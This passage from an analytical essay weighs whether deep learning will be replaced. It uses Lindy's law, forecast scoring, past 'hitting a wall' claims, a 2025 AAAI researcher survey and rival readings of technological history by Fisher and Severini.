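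Alexander argues that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets the increasing difficulty of making advances, which keeps the time between them roughly constant. Alexander treats the Lindy figures as an upper limit on the wait for the next advance, because AI research is growing unusually fast and AI systems will increasingly contribute to it.

Alexander also doesn't expect a long delay between the discovery and its use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. This argument is convincing for a successor that runs on GPUs, but one that needed new chips could take years longer, as Etched's experience suggests.

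Elsewhere in the essay, though, Alexander argues that leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm until scaling language models stops working. If so, the chance of replacement depends on how long scaling keeps working, and deep learning's age is a poor guide to that.

### Does any theory beat the baseline?

Lindy's law makes weak forecasts that are hard to prove wrong, because it gives reasonable odds to a wide range of lifetimes. In 1947 the triode, the basic amplifying tube, was about 41 years old, so the law would have given it a 24% chance of being replaced by 1960. CMOS was 20 years old in 1983 and would have had a 32% chance of lasting until 2026. Both happened, and neither would have been very surprising under the law.

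To beat it, a theory would have to state probabilities and do better over many cases. A common score for such forecasts is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

| Chance given to replacement within ten years | Score if replaced | Score if not replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law: 38% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
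| A confident theory: 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The confident theory does better on average only if fewer than about a quarter of such technologies are replaced. Neither a single case nor a collection of famous cases can show whether that is true.

None of the theories of paradigms, dominant designs, lock-in or transitions gives such probabilities, so nobody has shown that they beat the baseline. They may still contain useful information. Lindy's law gives the same forecast whether or not a rival is winning customers, and it would be odd to ignore a rival that had spread through three markets in five years. But only a fair sample of successes and failures could show how much a sign like that should change the odds.

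### Has deep learning hit a wall?

People have announced the end of deep learning's progress several times. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November and the much more capable GPT-4 the following March. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Progress continued through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

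These warnings were partly right. Marcus complained that models made things up, which they still do, and wanted neural networks combined with symbolic methods. Developers now routinely connect models to proof checkers and other conventional programs. Sutskever was talking about one source of progress, and developers did turn to others. The mistake was to treat a problem with one method of improvement as a limit on the whole technology.

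Optimists have made bad forecasts too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2021.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* presented the result as showing that the industry was spending its money on a dead end. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reported growing doubts about scaling.

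But the question was about scaling up the methods of the time, not whether deep learning would be replaced. Someone who expected AGI to need a new architecture trained by gradient descent would have answered "unlikely" while expecting deep learning to last. Someone else could have expected scaling to produce AGI, which would then invent a successor to deep learning.

Another of the survey's results is better evidence of doubts about deep learning itself. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, over 60% of respondents thought human-like reasoning would need at least some symbolic methods. Even this view is compatible with a hybrid that relies mostly on a neural network.

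The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies (AAAI, 2025). Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, for example. The 76% may therefore be a share of fewer than 475 people, and the people who chose that question's topic may have had stronger views. The panel behind the survey worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models trained to reason at length had only just appeared.

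Experts' forecasts can also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023. Answers also differed substantially depending on how the question was worded. In a 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at about 30% or lower, and another quarter at about 81% or higher. None of these experts has a track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to judge whose forecasts to trust.

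### Rival readings of history

Fisher and Severini argue that forecasts about AI differ largely because people interpret the history of technology differently. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with "skeptics", who doubt it. The two groups disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially.

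The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, have looked at much the same data. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but thinks that successive technologies together produce exponential growth. Modis thinks their combined growth also follows an S-curve and will level off. Early data can't distinguish these two views, as the arithmetic in the previous section showed.

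Extrapolating continued growth and fitting S-curves have both produced bad forecasts. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at about 72% of the population, though he did not present this as a rigorous forecast. Internet use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising.

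Surveys don't necessarily avoid the problem. Fisher and Severini point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relied on polls of experts rather than on Kurzweil's curves. But only 31% of those invited responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to respond.

Fisher and Severini conclude that questions about AI's future may never be fully answerable. That seems right for very broad questions, such as whether progress is naturally exponential. It seems too pessimistic for the question of whether gradient-trained networks will still lead in 2036, because people who disagree completely about history can still agree on how to check the answer.

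Beliefs about history can also influence the outcome. Fisher and Severini warn that if companies and governments think AGI is inevitable, competition may lead them to build it. Similarly, investors who expect deep learning to keep improving could pay for more chips and research, which would help it improve, while rival approaches lack the money needed to test them.
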